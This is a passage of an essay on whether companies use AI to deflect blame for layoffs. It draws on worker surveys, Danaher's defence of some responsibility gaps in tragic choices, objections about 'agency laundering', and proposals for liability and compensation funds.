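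Workers do not seem convinced when employers blame layoffs on AI. *The Majority of Employees See 'AI Layoffs' As an Excuse* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026) reports a Harris Poll in which nearly 70 percent of workers believed that employers often use "AI layoffs" as an excuse for cutting costs. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that when Qantas announced 850 job cuts and some outsourcing as part of an AI-driven overhaul in November 2026, a union accused the airline of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". Some executives have become warier. In *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (Axios, 2026), Andy Challenger, of a firm that tracks job cuts, warns that a reputation for trying to replace staff with software can "taint a company".

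Employers may also hide AI's part in layoffs. CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans who had lost their jobs in the previous two years. Just over half believed that AI or automation had contributed, but only 22 percent said their employer had confirmed it. Workers can be wrong about why they were dismissed, but if naming AI reliably reduced blame, employers would have little reason not to confirm its role, and Meta would have had less reason to insist that people made its decisions.

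This evidence does not show whether any company adopted AI to avoid blame. Announcements show what a company chose to say, but nobody knows what it would have said, or whom it would have dismissed, without the software. Silence is just as hard to interpret, because a company may keep quiet for legal reasons, and a manager who uses a program to feel less guilty has no need to announce it. Internal records, such as messages in which managers discuss how a choice of software would look, would be better evidence, and lawsuits like the one against Meta can make them public. Researchers could also compare the lawsuits, resignations and job applications that followed similar layoffs at companies that did and did not let a program choose whom to dismiss.

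### Should someone always answer for the harm?

Feier and colleagues think their results show a need for institutions that hold companies, "and ultimately individuals", liable for the harm that their artificial agents cause. They argue that people behave better when they expect others to punish them, so if the public punishes those who use machines less, the law has to deter them instead. The students in their experiment did not exploit this leniency by delegating more to the machine, but the researchers warn that others might once it became widely known.

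If a company owes the same damages for a program's mistake as for an employee's, it gains no legal advantage from automating, but it would still benefit from any public leniency. To cancel that benefit, a court would have to award higher damages for the program's mistake. In the puzzle experiment, the surcharge would be 44 cents per failure. A surcharge would make sense only if the leniency were real, and the larger experiment on advice suggests that people are no more lenient towards those who use machines than towards those who use people. If the leniency is not real, a surcharge would discourage companies from using software that makes fewer mistakes than their staff. Equal liability avoids that risk whichever experiment is right.

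Danaher described the retribution gap as a problem in 2016 but later defended some gaps of this kind. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) discusses choices in which moral obligations conflict and no option satisfies them all. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it must fail one of them. Some philosophers reply that she cannot have a duty to do the impossible, or that she should simply save the patient with more years of healthy life ahead. Danaher, following the philosophers Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, answers that neither argument removes the other patient's claim, and that the doctor would be right to feel it.

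According to Danaher, people cope with such choices in three ways. They can persuade themselves that the choice was not really tragic, which rewards ignorance. They can take responsibility for it, which builds character but exposes them to guilt and to harsh judgement from others for a choice that had no right answer. Or they can delegate it, which usually moves the distress onto someone else, as when technology companies pay content moderators to look at disturbing material. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to one could spare everybody. Danaher argues that this works only if society accepts that nobody is responsible for the result, because blaming the person who delegated would return the burden to them.

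Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that actually weigh the competing claims, and grants that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions. Software can also make a tragic choice more painful, because its designers may have to spell out trade-offs that a human decision-maker could leave vague. For example, someone would have to tell the layoffs program how much a day of sick leave counts against an employee.

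The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci raises the main objection. Suppose hospital managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments, and something goes wrong. They would have been responsible had they divided the money themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why choosing a machine should change that. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the machine's choice leaves someone wronged, much as two parties can reasonably send a dispute to an arbitrator and accept the ruling. The more basic reply is that managers who face a truly tragic choice would not deserve blame even if they made it themselves, so delegating does not let them escape blame they deserve.

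The comparison with an arbitrator is less persuasive for a company. Both sides of a dispute usually agree to the arbitrator, who has no stake in the result. A company picks its own software, sets its goals and profits from the outcome, and the people it harms have no say. It also has a strong incentive to describe an ordinary cost-cutting decision as a tragic necessity. Danaher takes this worry seriously and calls it "agency laundering". Other philosophers illustrate it with Facebook's denial of responsibility for anti-Semitic advertising that its automated system had made possible. The proposed safeguard is to discuss openly, before anyone delegates, whether the choice really is tragic and whether delegating is worth the loss of human agency.

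On that test, the layoffs example contains several decisions that deserve different answers. If the company cannot survive without cutting ten jobs, choosing between equally good employees may be tragic, and there is some case for sparing the manager that burden. Cutting the jobs at all is a business decision that someone made. Penalising people for having been ill is a mistake that somebody could have caught, and no conflict of duties excuses it.

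It is also uncertain how much relief a machine gives. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, dictators who shared a decision with a computer felt less responsible than those who decided alone, but not clearly less guilty. Most people do not seem to want the relief either. One of Danaher's examples of a tragic choice is having to pick one good cause over another. Hüholt and Szech gave their participants a similar choice, between two children's charities, and only 17 percent of the students who could hand it to an AI did so.

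### Paying victims without blaming anyone

The two positions are closer on compensation than on blame. In a review on Jotwell, a legal scholar points out that Danaher is concerned more with moral responsibility than with legal liability. Danaher suggests social insurance funds that would pay people harmed by a delegated decision without holding any individual liable. The new European directive allows something similar. When victims cannot get compensation because no company is liable or the liable one is insolvent, member states may pay them from a fund, preferably one that does not use public money.

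A fund compensates the victim but does little about the incentive that worries Feier and colleagues. If every company pays the same contribution, one that uses carelessly built software costs the others money without losing any itself. Contributions that rise with each company's record of harm would restore the pressure to avoid harm, much as motor insurers charge drivers more after an accident, without anyone having to decide who deserves blame.

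Holding individuals liable is harder to justify. The manager who signs the list may be the easiest person to sue, but Elish's accident cases show how readily people blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. Danaher also warns against rushing to fill every gap in responsibility. The company chose the software and can test it, change it or stop using it, so making the company liable gives the incentive to the party best able to act on it.
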